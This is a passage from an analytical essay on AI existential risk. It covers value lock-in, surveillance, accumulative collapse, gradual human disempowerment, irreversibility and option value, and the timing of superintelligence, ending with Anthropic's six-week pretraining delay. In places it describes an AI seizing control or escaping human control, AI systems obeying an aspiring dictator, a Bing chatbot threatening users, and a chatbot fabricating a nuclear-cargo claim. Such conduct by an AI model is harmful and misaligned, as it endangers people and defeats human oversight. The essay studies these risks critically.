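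Agreement wouldn't remove the danger either. Bostrom imagines a reliable genie that offers humanity its choice of future. Even if everyone wanted the same future, they might choose one that looked wonderful but was a terrible mistake.

One response is to protect people's ability to change course and leave the content of the future open. This appeals to people who disagree about nearly everything else, and it fits Bostrom's point about option value, but it can't be the whole answer. Most people would want the ban on slavery to last forever. Germany's constitution has forbidden any amendment that would weaken its protection of human dignity since 1949, and the country's history suggests why its drafters did not want to keep that option open. MacAskill notes that refusing to lock in one's values can seem reckless if it risks letting fascists take over later, but fascists can use the same reasoning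 to justify locking in their own values.

So lock-in is objectionable only when people who would suffer under an arrangement have no say in it and no way out. People will still disagree about many borderline cases, but this criterion covers the Stalin example and the permanently disenfranchised minority that Bostrom's categories leave out. It also makes lock-in harder for policy to address than extinction, since a government can't commission a neutral agency to prevent injustice as easily as one to prevent asteroid impacts.

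### When preventing extinction causes lock-in

Preventing extinction can make lock-in more likely. Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis is that if technology keeps advancing, it will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely unless the world changes how it governs itself. He has in mind much more effective policing and strong global governance. In an extreme version, everyone would wear cameras and microphones, and software would watch for anyone preparing an attack. Bostrom left open whether such powers would be worth having overall and accepted that they could help despots resist rebellion.

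The astronomer Ćirković, in *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect*, thinks that oppression would also create some of the people the surveillance was meant to catch. He names the effect after a physicist in Liu Cixin's novel *The Three-Body Problem* who sees Red Guards beat her father to death and later invites aliens to invade the Earth. A fictional character is weak evidence, but brutal governments plausibly do radicalise some of their victims. Ćirković recommends working against totalitarian movements and mapping possible technologies to identify the dangerous ones in advance, neither of which requires building new tools of control.

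*Enlightenment Values in a Vulnerable World* goes further and argues that empowering a global government would probably increase existential risk overall, even if Bostrom's hypothesis is true. That seems too confident, because the overall effect depends on how likely the devastating technology is and how badly the government would behave, and nobody has good estimates of either.

As a made-up example, suppose the risk over the next century is 5% for extinction and 2% for permanent tyranny, and a surveillance programme would change these to 3% and 6%. An agency responsible only for preventing extinction would approve the programme, because it would cut that risk by two-fifths. Under Bostrom's maxipok rule, which counts every existential catastrophe, the programme would be a mistake, because the total risk would rise from 7% to 9%. But if the tyranny would last only 10,000 years, it would not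 count under maxipok, and the rule would again support the programme. Someone who cared about the $10^{11}$ people living under that tyranny might well want a different rule.

This is a good reason not to create an institution concerned only with extinction, but it doesn't justify rejecting every strong measure, because some are less dangerous than others. The treaty that Yudkowsky and Soares want would require inspecting large data centres, which are few and conspicuous, and inspectors could do this without monitoring private conversations. The danger would grow if researchers found ways to build superintelligence on ordinary computers, because enforcing the treaty would then require inspecting computers in people's homes.

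Alignment research has a milder version of the problem. It needs no surveillance and is probably the least controversial way to reduce the risk of an AI takeover. But *AGI and Lock-in* describes a route to lock-in that begins with an AGI that reliably does what its makers want. A researcher who worked out how to build one would make an AI takeover much less likely, but could also give an aspiring dictator a dependable army. Whether that happened would depend on whom the systems obey and whether they refuse orders to help seize power.

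## The view that everyday AI harms can add up to permanent loss

Kasirzadeh, a philosopher at Carnegie Mellon University, argues that an existential catastrophe could build up from harms that nobody would call existential at the time. It could happen without an obvious turning point like a dictator taking power with an AI army or an AI escaping human control.

Kasirzadeh contrasts two hypotheses. On the decisive hypothesis, a superintelligent AI abruptly causes human extinction or an irreversible decline in humanity's potential. Ord took this view in 2020, when he wrote that an existential catastrophe must by its nature be "the decisive moment of human history". On the accumulative hypothesis, less severe disruptions build up and weaken society's resilience until a triggering event causes an irreversible collapse. She models this on climate change, where each emission seems minor but their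 combined effect may be irreversible.

Under the accumulative hypothesis, a final event still triggers the catastrophe, but that event can be modest because earlier harms have left society less able to withstand it. Similarly, a cigarette end that a forest would survive in spring can burn it down after a dry summer.

### From a small failure to a collapse

Kasirzadeh uses systems analysis, the study of how connected parts affect one another, to trace the process in four steps. First, something goes wrong in one place, such as a bug in one AI model. The error then spreads to other systems that rely on that model. Next it grows, either because each system builds on the last one's mistakes or through a feedback loop, as when a government steps up surveillance, citizens resist, and the government responds with more surveillance. Finally, the whole network crosses a threshold beyond which even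 a small disturbance changes how it works. She applies this analysis to the economy, politics and the military, which all affect each other.

A simple model, which is not hers, shows why the threshold matters. Suppose that each failure causes $R$ further failures on average. As long as $R$ is below 1, a single failure leads to a total of

$$1 + R + R^2 + R^3 + \cdots = \frac{1}{1-R}$$

failures. If $R$ is 0.5, the total is 2. Now suppose that five separate harms each raise $R$ by 0.1. The first raises the total from 2 to 2.5, and the fourth raises it from 5 to 10. The fifth brings $R$ to 1, where the only limit is the number of things that can fail. An assessor who looked at each harm alone, in an otherwise healthy world, would find that it added half a failure, and might reasonably approve all five.

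Kasirzadeh illustrates the hypothesis with a thought experiment set in 2040, which she calls the "perfect storm MISTER". MISTER stands for manipulation, insecurity, surveillance and erosion of trust, economic destabilisation, and rights infringement. In this scenario, fakes have made rational public debate nearly impossible. Criminals break into homes through smart refrigerators, and small private laboratories use AI to develop deadlier pathogens. Automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025, and the richest 0.1% control over 70% of the world's wealth.

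Then an AI-driven cyberattack hits power grids on three continents. The blackouts crash financial markets that were already unstable, and people riot. Years of disinformation have left them too divided to restore order, so governments can't coordinate a response, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

Each link is believable, but the trigger, simultaneous blackouts on three continents, would be a disaster even for a society with honest media and full employment. A shock that a healthy society could easily absorb would be a better test of the hypothesis.

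Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen (2022) had already proposed a more cautious version in *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor*. They use Ord's idea of an existential risk factor, something that makes an existential catastrophe more likely or leaves people less able to respond to one, without necessarily being one itself. A war between great powers is the usual example. They suggest that existing AI could also be a risk factor, even if nobody ever builds artificial general intelligence. For instance, the perception of an AI arms race between the United States and China could discourage cooperation, tempt both countries to skimp on safety, and make armed conflict more likely.

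On this version, everyday harms only have to raise the chance of something else that could destroy civilisation. In one case, American forces nearly boarded a Chinese ship because a chatbot had made up a claim that the ship carried nuclear cargo. How much everyday harms raise the risk is unknown. Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen mostly set aside the ways AI could reduce the same risks, so their argument doesn't establish whether AI raises the overall risk.

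### Losing influence while everything works

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes a future in which AI becomes better and cheaper than people at almost every job, including making decisions and keeping others company. People gradually lose influence over the economy, culture and the state, until they can't get it back. In this scenario, the loss happens without a collapse and doesn't require an AI to plot against people or a ruler to want it.

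According to this argument, these systems serve people partly because people steer them deliberately, by voting or choosing what to buy, and partly because the systems depend on people's work and spending. In the United States, roughly 60% of national income goes to labour, and consumer spending makes up around 70% of the economy. Companies grow coffee, for example, because people who earn wages want it and can pay for it. If AI did the work, most people would have less to spend, and companies would have less reason to care what those people wanted.

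Rulers could also come to need people less, even without planning it. Governments funded by oil revenue already depend less on their citizens, and the same could happen to governments funded by taxes on AI companies. Culture depends on people too, because an ideology that ruins the communities that adopt it tends to disappear with them. It could survive if AI systems kept spreading it.

Using one of these systems to correct another could still leave people dependent. If a government taxed AI companies and paid everyone an income, this would prevent poverty, but citizens would then depend on a state that no longer depended on them. Competition also penalises anyone who limits their use of AI. A company that insists on human managers may lose customers to one that doesn't, and a cautious country may fall behind a reckless one.

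Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two degrees of disempowerment. In the milder one, people may be richer than ever but decide very little. In the more extreme one, AI systems outbid people for land, energy and raw materials, and people struggle to meet basic needs in a booming economy. This outcome could plausibly end in extinction. Both processes look very different from the collapse Kasirzadeh describes.

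| | Decisive takeover | Accumulative collapse | Gradual disempowerment |
|---|---|---|---|
| How it happens | An AI seizes control | Weakened systems fail together | AI replaces people role by role |
| The economy afterwards | Serves the AI's goals | Lies in ruins | May be growing fast |
| Why people could not reverse it | The AI stops them | They would have to be unable to rebuild | They have no leverage left |

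Disempowerment that accompanies economic growth could be harder to notice than a blackout, because growth normally looks like success. Kulveit and colleagues therefore propose new measurements, such as AI's share of national income and the fraction of major corporate decisions that AI systems make. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), which examines disempowerment in actual chatbot use, suggests watching for an intermediate stage, since people will probably compete with teams of people and AI assistants before they compete with independent AI agents. If such teams win work because they are efficient, but what they produce no longer reflects human values, people could start to lose influence while they still hold the jobs.

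One objection is that people would own the AI companies, so the profits would still go to humans with human wants. Kulveit and colleagues cite a reply from the AI researcher Beren Millidge that England's landed aristocrats owned most of the country's wealth before the industrial revolution, yet still lost power to entrepreneurs who were better at using the new technology. The comparison is helpful but incomplete, since the aristocrats mostly stayed rich. The objection also doesn't address people who own no shares.

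### How far the comparison with social media goes

Nobody can yet observe a civilisation that AI has slowly undermined, so in *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks*, Li, Jiang and Liu (2026) look to social media for evidence. They argue that safety work concentrates on vivid catastrophes and single outputs, and so tends to underestimate harms that depend on a long history of use. They call this tendency "trajectory neglect".

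One example given for this view is a person who keeps asking an AI assistant whether a quarrel proves that other people can't be trusted. Each answer is sympathetic and breaks no rule, so a reviewer who read it alone would approve it. Over many conversations, though, the assistant may learn which explanation the person prefers and keep offering it, until the person finds other explanations harder to consider.

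Research on social media offers some support for this view. Brady and colleagues found that people who got positive feedback for expressing moral outrage were more likely to express it again, even though a moderator might not have objected to any single post. Beyens and colleagues found that wellbeing rose with social media use for some teenagers and fell for others, so an average could hide those whose wellbeing fell.

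The evidence on chatbots is newer and more mixed. Ibrahim and colleagues reported that three weeks with an overly agreeable AI affected where people sought advice and how satisfying they found dealing with other people. In a four-week trial, Fang and colleagues found no significant effects from the types of chatbot use they assigned. People who chose to use the chatbot more did worse, but their troubles may have caused the extra use.

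These findings support the early steps of Kasirzadeh's analysis, in which small effects spread and reinforce each other, but not the last step. Li and colleagues focus on harm to users and institutions, and they present the comparison as a guide to what researchers should investigate, not as proof that AI has the same effects. In about two decades, social media hasn't clearly caused the collapse of any society that uses it heavily.

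### Why would nobody recover?

Kasirzadeh considers the objection that civilisations have collapsed before without causing an unrecoverable loss for humanity. She replies that the modern world is much more tightly connected, and points to how quickly COVID-19 disrupted economies and supply chains everywhere. This explains why a collapse might be global, but not why it would be permanent. COVID-19 is also an awkward example, since most economies recovered within a few years, partly because the same connections carried vaccines around the world.

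In the formula from *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, her reply is a reason to raise the probability of a catastrophe but not to change $Q$, the chance that the catastrophe stops short of permanent loss. There is some reason to think $Q$ is high. 80,000 Hours discusses this in *Luisa Rodriguez on why global catastrophes seem unlikely to kill us all*, an interview with a researcher who wrote a series of articles on whether humanity would rebuild after a collapse. Humanity would have to survive a catastrophe to recover from it, though survival would not guarantee recovery.

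Kasirzadeh's best available answer is that the harms that cause the collapse could also damage what survivors need. *Projections of Earth's Technosphere* (2026) models recovery with two quantities, the fraction of a civilisation that survives and the delay before it rebuilds. People can improve both by storing essential knowledge or seeds, as in the Svalbard vault, which holds more than a million samples. By the same logic, AI could make both worse. Survivors would struggle if the only repair manuals were on servers that nobody could power, or if they couldn't tell real manuals from fake ones.

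People who rely on AI might also forget how to do things. *The enrichment paradox* (2026) cites a finding that after doctors had used AI for twelve weeks to look for bowel growths that can become cancerous, their detection rate without it was 21% lower. The paper's mathematical model assumes that learning requires both existing ability and practice, and that people forget what they don't use. In the model, once AI passes a critical level of capability, people become irreversibly dependent on it. The model was inspired by a bacterium that lives inside a host and has irreversibly lost most of its genes because the host does the work for it.

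But a collapse that switched off the AI would also force survivors to start practising again. Some would remember their old trades, and others could learn from books. Recovery might take centuries and would be terrible for everyone who lived through it, but a long delay alone does not make a loss permanent. A further disaster, such as a war or an engineered plague, could wipe out a civilisation that was still rebuilding. That is a plausible route to extinction, although the second disaster would be a large part of the cause.

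The skills argument fits gradual disempowerment better, because in that scenario the AI is still running. People who had forgotten how to manage a power grid would have a strong reason not to take it back from the AI running it. Kulveit and colleagues therefore better explain why the loss would be permanent. The weak point in their argument is the earlier assumption that people would let themselves become that dependent on AI.

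Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that both scenarios include only feedback loops that make matters worse, although technological change has repeatedly provoked resistance. English textile workers smashed power looms in 1811 and 1812, and Hollywood's writers struck in 2023 partly over AI. Many of the workers AI now threatens are highly skilled, which may help them organise. The United States, the European Union and China also regulate AI very differently, so people are unlikely to lose influence everywhere at the same pace. Jedlička thinks the mere expectation of a dangerous AI could provoke a reaction strong enough to redirect its development, which he calls a social singularity.

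The criticism is partly unfair. Kasirzadeh's surveillance loop includes citizens who resist, and her account allows for temporary recoveries. Resistance can also fail, as the loom-breakers' did, and Jedlička accepts that a suppressed revolt can strengthen the existing order. Differences between countries help only if the cautious ones can keep up, and Kulveit and colleagues worry that the strongest economies would be those where people had the least power.

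Jedlička concedes that societies may have been lucky so far, and that a more intelligent AI could defeat their usual ways of correcting themselves. He and Kulveit and colleagues may each be right about a different period, since resistance can probably redirect AI only while people still have leverage. The outcome therefore depends heavily on whether people object before their loss of influence becomes obvious.

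### Common causes and separate cures

In *AI Poses Doomsday Risks*, Brauner and Chan (2023), volunteers who helped draft the 2023 extinction statement and collect signatures for it, reject the charge that the statement distracted from present harms. They think present harms and extinction risk have the same root causes.

One cause is that nobody knows how to design AI systems that reliably do what their makers intend. The hospital algorithm is a small example, since it predicted costs when its makers wanted to find the sickest patients. With a superintelligence, a slightly wrong goal would be fatal. The other causes are competition and weak accountability. Microsoft rushed out a Bing chatbot that threatened and insulted its users. The Dutch tax authority relied on AI risk profiles for efficiency, wrongly accused tens of thousands of families of fraud, and pushed them into poverty.

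Brauner and Chan propose four remedies for both problems:

- democratic oversight of computing power and data
- independent audits of AI companies
- human oversight of critical decisions, and no very risky uses such as lethal autonomous weapons
- more money for safety and for research on social effects, and less for making AI smarter

Sætra and Danaher (2023), in *Resolving the battle of short- vs. long-term AI risks*, also want people to tackle both kinds of risk at once, though for a reason other than common causes. They argue that ordinary risk management already copes with very different dangers side by side. A chemical company, for instance, has to prevent spills this year and also prepare for a future in which its whole business may no longer be viable. Sensible executives would plan for both, in proportion to each risk.

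Sætra and Danaher suggest starting with a matrix that sorts risks by likelihood and impact. They tentatively place extinction from runaway AI at low likelihood and very high impact, and bias at extremely high likelihood and lower impact. This would help the two camps see where they disagree. But a matrix that places each risk separately could easily miss the danger Kasirzadeh describes, which comes from harms combining. Each of the five harms that together raised $R$ from 0.5 to 1 would look mild in the matrix.

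Two problems with the same cause may need different remedies. Smoking causes both lung cancer and heart disease, and quitting helps prevent both, but removing a tumour does nothing for the arteries. Brauner and Chan accept that work on present harms sometimes differs from work on extinction. Their best answer is that most of their proposals resemble quitting, because they act before the damage is done. If companies had to let auditors in and wait for the results, there would be more time to catch both biased and dangerous models.

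The auditors would still need different tests. Researchers could find the hospital algorithm's mistake because they had medical records that showed how ill the patients were. There is no comparable record of what a very capable model would do if it could escape control. Solving one problem would not solve the others either. Kulveit and colleagues stress that people could lose their influence even if every AI system did exactly what its owner asked.

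Both papers on slow catastrophe recommend different methods for different risks. Kasirzadeh wants centralised international control of superintelligence, roughly like the system that limits the spread of nuclear weapons. For accumulating harms, she wants a network of regulators who each watch one sector and share what they find, much as financial regulators look for risks to the whole banking system. Kulveit and colleagues say that gradual disempowerment needs substantially different research and policies from a sudden takeover. If they are right, there is more specialised work than supporters of separation thought, and some of it belongs to economists and sociologists.

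Defending work on everyday harms mainly by their contribution to existential risk is also dangerous because, as Kasirzadeh notes, not all of them have existential implications. Detroit owed Robert Williams compensation for his wrongful arrest, but the arrest added almost nothing to the chance that civilisation will collapse, so an official who ranked harms by that standard would put it near the bottom of the list.

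## What irreversibility adds to severity

Detroit's settlement with Robert Williams could not give back the time he had spent in custody, so in that sense his arrest was irreversible too. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein makes the same point about losses in general in *Two Conceptions of Irreversible Environmental Harm* (2008). Time runs in only one direction, so someone who plays tennis this afternoon instead of working will never get the afternoon back. If irreversibility helps to set AI extinction risk apart, it has to mean something narrower than this.

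Sunstein wrote about forests, endangered species and the climate, and in *Irreversibility* (2010) he extended the analysis to public health and medicine. He considers several possible meanings of "irreversibility", which have quite different implications for extinction.

### Cost, seriousness and uniqueness

There is often no sharp line between what people can and can't reverse. A government can replant a forest if it spends enough, so it is usually more useful to ask how much reversal would cost. By this measure, the hospital algorithm that disadvantaged Black patients was cheap to correct, a monopoly in AI chips would be expensive to break up, and removing a dictator with a robot army might take a war. Extinction is beyond this measure because no sum would reverse it and nobody would be left to spend the money, although no sum can reverse a single death either.

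Alternatively, irreversibility may only make a harm more serious. Sunstein calls it "a kind of amplifier" and observes that losing a wisdom tooth is irreversible but no reason for special precautions. American courts reason similarly when asked to halt a project before trial. They require the threatened harm to be serious as well as irreparable. *In Quest of an Extensible Multi-Level Harm Taxonomy for Adversarial AI* (Khan and Prithula, 2026) likewise treats reversibility and duration as attributes that change how severe a harm is.

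If irreversibility only amplifies severity, it is not a separate consideration, and it is easy to count twice. Sunstein compares pollution that kills 200 people with pollution that makes 200 people ill. The deaths are worse largely because nobody recovers from them, so anyone who ranks them as worse has already taken irreversibility into account. Both axes of Bostrom's grid also include permanence. Extinction is in the worst cell partly because it is permanent, so an extra penalty for irreversibility would count that permanence twice.

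The idea that irreversibility amplifies severity fits lock-in better. An unjust regime's total harm is roughly the harm it does each year multiplied by the number of years it lasts. A regime that became harder to overthrow with every decade could therefore do enormous harm without being unusually cruel.

Sunstein finds another idea of irreversibility in environmental ethics, where an irreversible loss is the loss of something unique. An artificial watercourse would not replace a wild river, even if it carried the same water through the same valley, because people value the river partly for its origins and history. This idea fits human extinction closely, and it is close to what Frick means by saying that humanity has final value. But it also fits an individual death, since no parent thinks that another child would replace the one who died. It fits only some cases of lock-in, such as a regime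 that wiped out a language, but not a regime that only overtaxed its subjects forever.

The uniqueness of something, such as the last copy of a minor novel, doesn't settle how much to spend on preventing its loss. On Sunstein's account, irreversibility in this sense doesn't imply any particular policy. It is mostly a warning against treating certain losses as ordinary costs.

### Irreversible harms and irreversible decisions

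In *The Concept of Irreversibility*, the philosopher Neil Manson (2007) distinguishes thermodynamic, medical and economic senses of irreversibility. He asks what each sense applies to, and whether it is purely descriptive or partly a value judgement. Ash will not turn back into wood, a ruined kidney will not recover, and a company will not get back what it spent on a failed advertising campaign. People call all three irreversible, but physics is what keeps the ash from becoming wood again, while a hospital that does transplants might be able to replace the kidney.

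Manson's question about what "irreversible" applies to is helpful for AI, because people in this dispute apply the word to both harms and decisions. Suppose a regulator approves a drug and it kills ten patients. Their deaths are irreversible, but the regulator can still withdraw the approval and save the next ten. Most fatal accidents, including those involving AI, are like this.

With extinction, the harm and the decision that led to it are both irreversible. Lock-in can make a decision irreversible before much harm has occurred. A parliament that handed its army to an AI system loyal to one man might see no change for the first year. By the time he began arresting people, the parliament would have no way to take the army back.

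Irreversibility can matter apart from severity here, because knowledge gained later is useless if nobody can undo the decision. The table shows how well each reading of "irreversible" fits.

| What "irreversible" means | Extinction | One person's death | Lock-in |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reversal costs too much | Impossible at any price | Impossible at any price | Possible in principle, perhaps at the price of a war |
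| The harm is more serious | Severity already includes this | Severity already includes this | Fits well, because the harm grows with time |
| Something unique is lost | Humanity | A person | Only in some cases, such as a lost culture |
| Choices are lost | Everyone's | The dead person's | Those of everyone outside the ruling group |

### What it is worth to wait

In 1974 the economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher considered whether to log a virgin redwood forest or preserve it. If loggers spare the forest this year, they can still cut it down next year, but nobody can restore it once they have cut it down. If officials don't yet know how much the forest will be worth to people, sparing it has an extra benefit, called option value, because they can learn more and still choose either option. According to Sunstein, Fisher later generalised the argument to any decision where the costs and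 benefits are uncertain, time may reduce the uncertainty, and at least one choice is irreversible.

A made-up example shows how this could work for AI. A company can deploy a system now or wait one period. Deployment brings a benefit of 10 in each of two periods. But there is a 20% chance that the system has a flaw, which would cause a harm of 100 in the second period instead of the benefit. Between the two periods, the company finds out whether the flaw exists.

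If the company can withdraw the system, it should deploy now. It collects the first payment, and withdraws the system before the second period if it turns out to be flawed. By waiting it would give up the first payment for nothing:

$$\text{deploy now: } 10 + 0.8 \times 10 = 18 \qquad\qquad \text{wait: } 0.8 \times 10 = 8$$

If the company can't withdraw the system, it will find out about the flaw and suffer the harm anyway. Waiting is still worth 8, but deploying now is worth

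$$10 + 0.8 \times 10 - 0.2 \times 100 = -2$$

Irreversibility matters here in addition to severity. The flaw is equally likely in both cases and would do equal harm if nobody stopped it, but the company should deploy if it can undo the decision and wait if it can't.

Irreversibility adds less if the harm is small. Deploying irreversibly is worth $18 - 0.2H$ for a harm of size $H$, which is more than 8 whenever $H$ is below 50. At a harm of 30, deploying now is worth 12, so the company should go ahead even though it can never take the system back.

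The example also supports Sunstein's view that reversibility is a matter of cost. Suppose the company can withdraw a flawed system by spending $C$. As long as $C$ is less than the harm, deploying now is worth $18 - 0.2C$, and waiting is better once $C$ exceeds 50. An expensive withdrawal can therefore justify waiting, just as an impossible one can. The only difference when withdrawal is impossible is that nothing but the size of the harm limits the loss.

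Whether the company should wait depends as much on what it would learn as on the size of the harm. If it would learn nothing by waiting, deploying later would be worth $0.8 \times 10 - 0.2 \times 100 = -12$, so it would never deploy and waiting would be worth 0. That is still better than the −2 from deploying now, but the company would be rejecting the system, not delaying it. If the harm is 80, learning changes the decision, because deploying now is worth 2. The company should wait if it will learn the truth, since waiting is then worth 8, and deploy now if it won't, since waiting is then worth 0.

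Irreversibility therefore justifies delay only when the possible harm is large enough and people will learn something useful in the meantime. No one could learn from an extinction, so they have to learn from tests, theory or weaker systems. They may also use the time for repairs. If the company spent the first period reducing the chance of a flaw from 20% to 5%, a later deployment would be worth $0.95 \times 10 - 0.05 \times 100 = 4.5$, even if the company never found out whether the flaw remained.

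Real tests are imperfect, and this matters more as the harm gets larger. Suppose a test never rejects a sound system but misses one flaw in ten. Deploying a system that passes the test is then worthwhile only if

$$0.8 \times 10 - 0.2 \times 0.1 \times H > 0$$

which means that $H$ has to be below 400. If the harm were a million, the company could rely on the test only if it missed fewer than one flaw in 25,000. An enormous harm is a very good reason not to deploy now, but it also makes it harder ever to justify deploying later. With something as bad as extinction and tests as weak as today's, the same reasoning that recommends a delay can easily end up recommending a ban.

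A decision can also become irreversible gradually, while the people involved still have the power to change it. Sunstein discusses a 1989 opinion by Stephen Breyer, then an appeals court judge, about a law that requires American agencies to study environmental effects before they decide on a project. Breyer reasoned that a later study may come too late, because administrators are reluctant to tear down what they have nearly finished. Similarly, a hospital could keep the right to cancel its contract for an AI diagnostic system, but that right would be of little use once the hospital had dismissed the staff who used to do the work.

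### When waiting is irreversible too

In *Irreversible and Catastrophic* (2006), Sunstein recommends spending money to keep options open when a harm is irreversible and poorly understood. But he warns that sometimes every option risks irreversible harm, and that regulation itself may cause it. For example, a country that gives up coal to protect the climate may build nuclear reactors, which also carry a risk of irreversible harm.

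The most obvious loss from delaying AI is the people who would die waiting for its benefits. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Dario Amodei (2026), who runs Anthropic, mentions that his father died of a disease that became curable just a few years later. Amodei expects AI to cure most major diseases within five to ten years. If he is right, delays will leave other families in the same position.

Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, builds a whole analysis on this cost. About 170,000 people die every day. He rejects the comparison of building superintelligence to Russian roulette, and prefers to compare it to risky surgery for a condition that will otherwise be fatal. In his simplest model, people have 40 years left to live on average without superintelligence. With it, they would have 1,400 years, because medicine would keep everyone's risk of death as low as a healthy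 20-year-old's. If launching it has a chance $x$ of killing everyone at once, it increases life expectancy when

$$(1 - x) \times 1{,}400 > 40 \quad\Rightarrow\quad x < 97\%$$

This figure is less extreme than it looks, because the model compares launching now only with never launching, a choice that almost nobody who wants a delay has to make. The figure also depends heavily on the 1,400-year life expectancy. If superintelligence raised life expectancy only from 40 years to 60, the threshold would be 33%.

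Bostrom then allows for delays during which safety improves. The best delay in these models is usually a few years at most, unless the initial risk is very high and safety work is slow. Very fast safety progress favours an earlier launch because it soon removes most of the risk, and very slow progress does too because people die waiting for improvements that hardly come. This agrees with Arrow and Fisher's lesson that waiting is worth only as much as what people can do with the time.

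A rough version of the trade-off is easy to work out. Let $r$ be the risk that a launch kills everyone, and suppose that safety work reduces it by a fifth each year. Let $m$ be the share of people who die each year from other causes. Waiting one more year is worthwhile roughly as long as

$$0.2\,r > m\,(1 - r)$$

The left side is the improvement in everyone's chance of surviving the launch. The right side is the share of people who would have benefited from a successful launch but die during the year. At 170,000 deaths a day, $m$ is about 0.8%. If $r$ starts at 10%, the left side is 2 percentage points in the first year of waiting and the right side is about 0.7. Waiting remains worthwhile for about four years, until the risk has fallen below 4%.

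Bostrom's models treat waiting as more harmful. They give everyone the same constant risk of death, 1 in 40 each year, so that people have 40 years left on average. In a real population with that average, the yearly death rate is only about a third as high, because most deaths come late in life. With $m$ at 2.5%, the first year of waiting in the example above would do slightly more harm than good, and the best choice would be to launch at once. So his models seem to exaggerate the harm of short delays considerably, though not of delays that last for decades.

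The results also depend on counting only people who are alive now. In a comment under the forum version, *Optimal timing for superintelligence*, Bostrom said that he would not endorse this as the right view all things considered, but thought its implications were worth working out. According to the introductory note to another copy, *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, he had also planned to study which timing would minimise existential risk, but set this aside because the text was already so long. Someone who counts the $10^{16}$ future lives in his earlier arithmetic would accept a far longer delay for the same improvement in safety.

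In *Full speed ahead*, Häggström describes Bostrom's paper as an argument for accelerating AI, a position he finds abhorrent in present circumstances. This is a bit unfair to the paper's recommendation, which Bostrom sums up as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". He would reach the capability quickly and then usually pause for months or a few years before full deployment, because researchers can learn most by studying the actual system. In his most detailed model, the decision-maker launches sooner if the system keeps passing safety tests and later if it keeps failing them, much as Arrow and Fisher would advise.

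The comparison with surgery has a more serious weakness. A heart patient decides whether to risk only their own life, while whoever launched a superintelligence would be risking the lives of eight billion people, including many who would refuse. Bostrom acknowledges that an early launch is better for people who are old, sick or poor than for someone young and comfortable, because they have less to lose and less time to wait. Sunstein raises a similar concern about precautions in general, because the burden of keeping options open may fall mostly on the people least able to bear it. Both points are good reasons to take the harm of delay seriously, but they don't explain why the people who want to gamble should be able to take that risk for everyone else.

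Each death during a delay is irreversible, but people can end the delay at any time, whereas nobody can undo a launch that kills everyone. If the losses on both sides were equally large and likely, this difference would favour waiting, at least while people were still learning.

Bostrom gives several reasons why a pause might not be easy to end, or might leave the world worse off. A temporary pause could become a permanent ban. Governments might build a powerful apparatus to enforce the pause and keep it afterward. Chips and algorithms could keep improving during the pause, so that AI advanced explosively once it ended. These dangers are real, but they depend on how a government designs the pause and how long it lasts, and they hardly apply when one company postpones one model.

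Another argument for waiting favors delaying the precautions rather than the technology. Sunstein reports the economist Thomas Schelling's view that future generations will almost certainly be richer than we are, so it makes no sense for us to pay for their problems. Later generations should also know more. This argument is somewhat persuasive for a problem like moderate warming, which our grandchildren may be better equipped to handle. It fails for extinction, because the people expected to handle the problem later would never exist if extinction happened first.

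### Anthropic's six weeks

Anthropic has postponed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the first and largest stage of training, and the company wanted time to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights. Amodei announced the delay in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published on 30 November 2026, in a passage quoted in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026). He says that no incident prompted the delay, and that six weeks is very substantial when leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. In the same piece, he argues that the risks of AI depend on choices by developers and governments rather than on fixed odds.

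Two of the conditions for option value clearly hold. The possible harm is large, and some of it would be irreversible, since a company can't recall weights that a thief has copied. Training is reversible, because Anthropic could delete the model. But a finished model is worth stealing, and after spending so much on it, the company would be under pressure to use it. Breyer makes this point about half-built projects. So it makes sense to improve security before training begins.

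It is less clear how much anyone can learn during the delay. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, modelled how the delay affects AI progress as a whole. *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) gives a median estimate that the delay postpones dangerous capabilities by two to three days. Anthropic continued its smaller-scale research during the delay, and its competitors did not stop. So the delay gives Anthropic at least six weeks to improve its own security, but it gives governments and researchers elsewhere almost no extra time to prepare.

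A very small reduction in extinction risk would also justify a delay this short. Even if the delay postponed every benefit of AI by two to three days, and those benefits would have prevented every death in that time, it would lead to between 340,000 and 510,000 deaths. With eight billion people alive, reducing the chance of extinction by about 0.005 percentage points, or one in 20,000, would save about as many lives in expectation, even without counting future generations. Nobody can measure a change that small, but better security for a single frontier model could plausibly achieve it if the risk is anywhere near what Amodei's critics think it is.

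Amodei has also proposed that companies wait 60 to 90 days before they use a new frontier model to help develop the next one, and Anthropic has adopted a 14-day version as an experiment. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, used the AI Futures Project's model to estimate that a 60-day wait would delay superintelligence by about four months and a 14-day wait by 37 days. They explain that the delays are short because research continues with the best model already in use, which is only slightly behind the new one. Amodei had written in September that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk, and both delays are much shorter than that.

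In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026), Häggström compares the situation to driving at 90 km/h through thick fog near the Grand Canyon. He had earlier described Amodei's plan as slowing to 50 km/h, but now thinks 85 would be more accurate. He wants the driver to stop. The comparison works because slowing down helps only if the driver can see the edge in time to brake, and in fog that thick, a driver going 50 would still reach the edge too fast to stop.

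How long to wait therefore depends mainly on how quickly researchers can learn to make such systems safe. Lifland thinks it will take many years to get the risk very low. No American company has a lead over China that long, so he wants an immediate pause in AI research and development while governments try to negotiate an international slowdown. If the talks failed and China seemed determined to race, he would resume as slowly as possible without losing the race. Amodei thinks a pause is neither feasible nor desirable, and believes it is possible to build AI safely. Both accept that a catastrophe could be irreversible, but they disagree about how much researchers would learn in a year and what China would do in the meantime.

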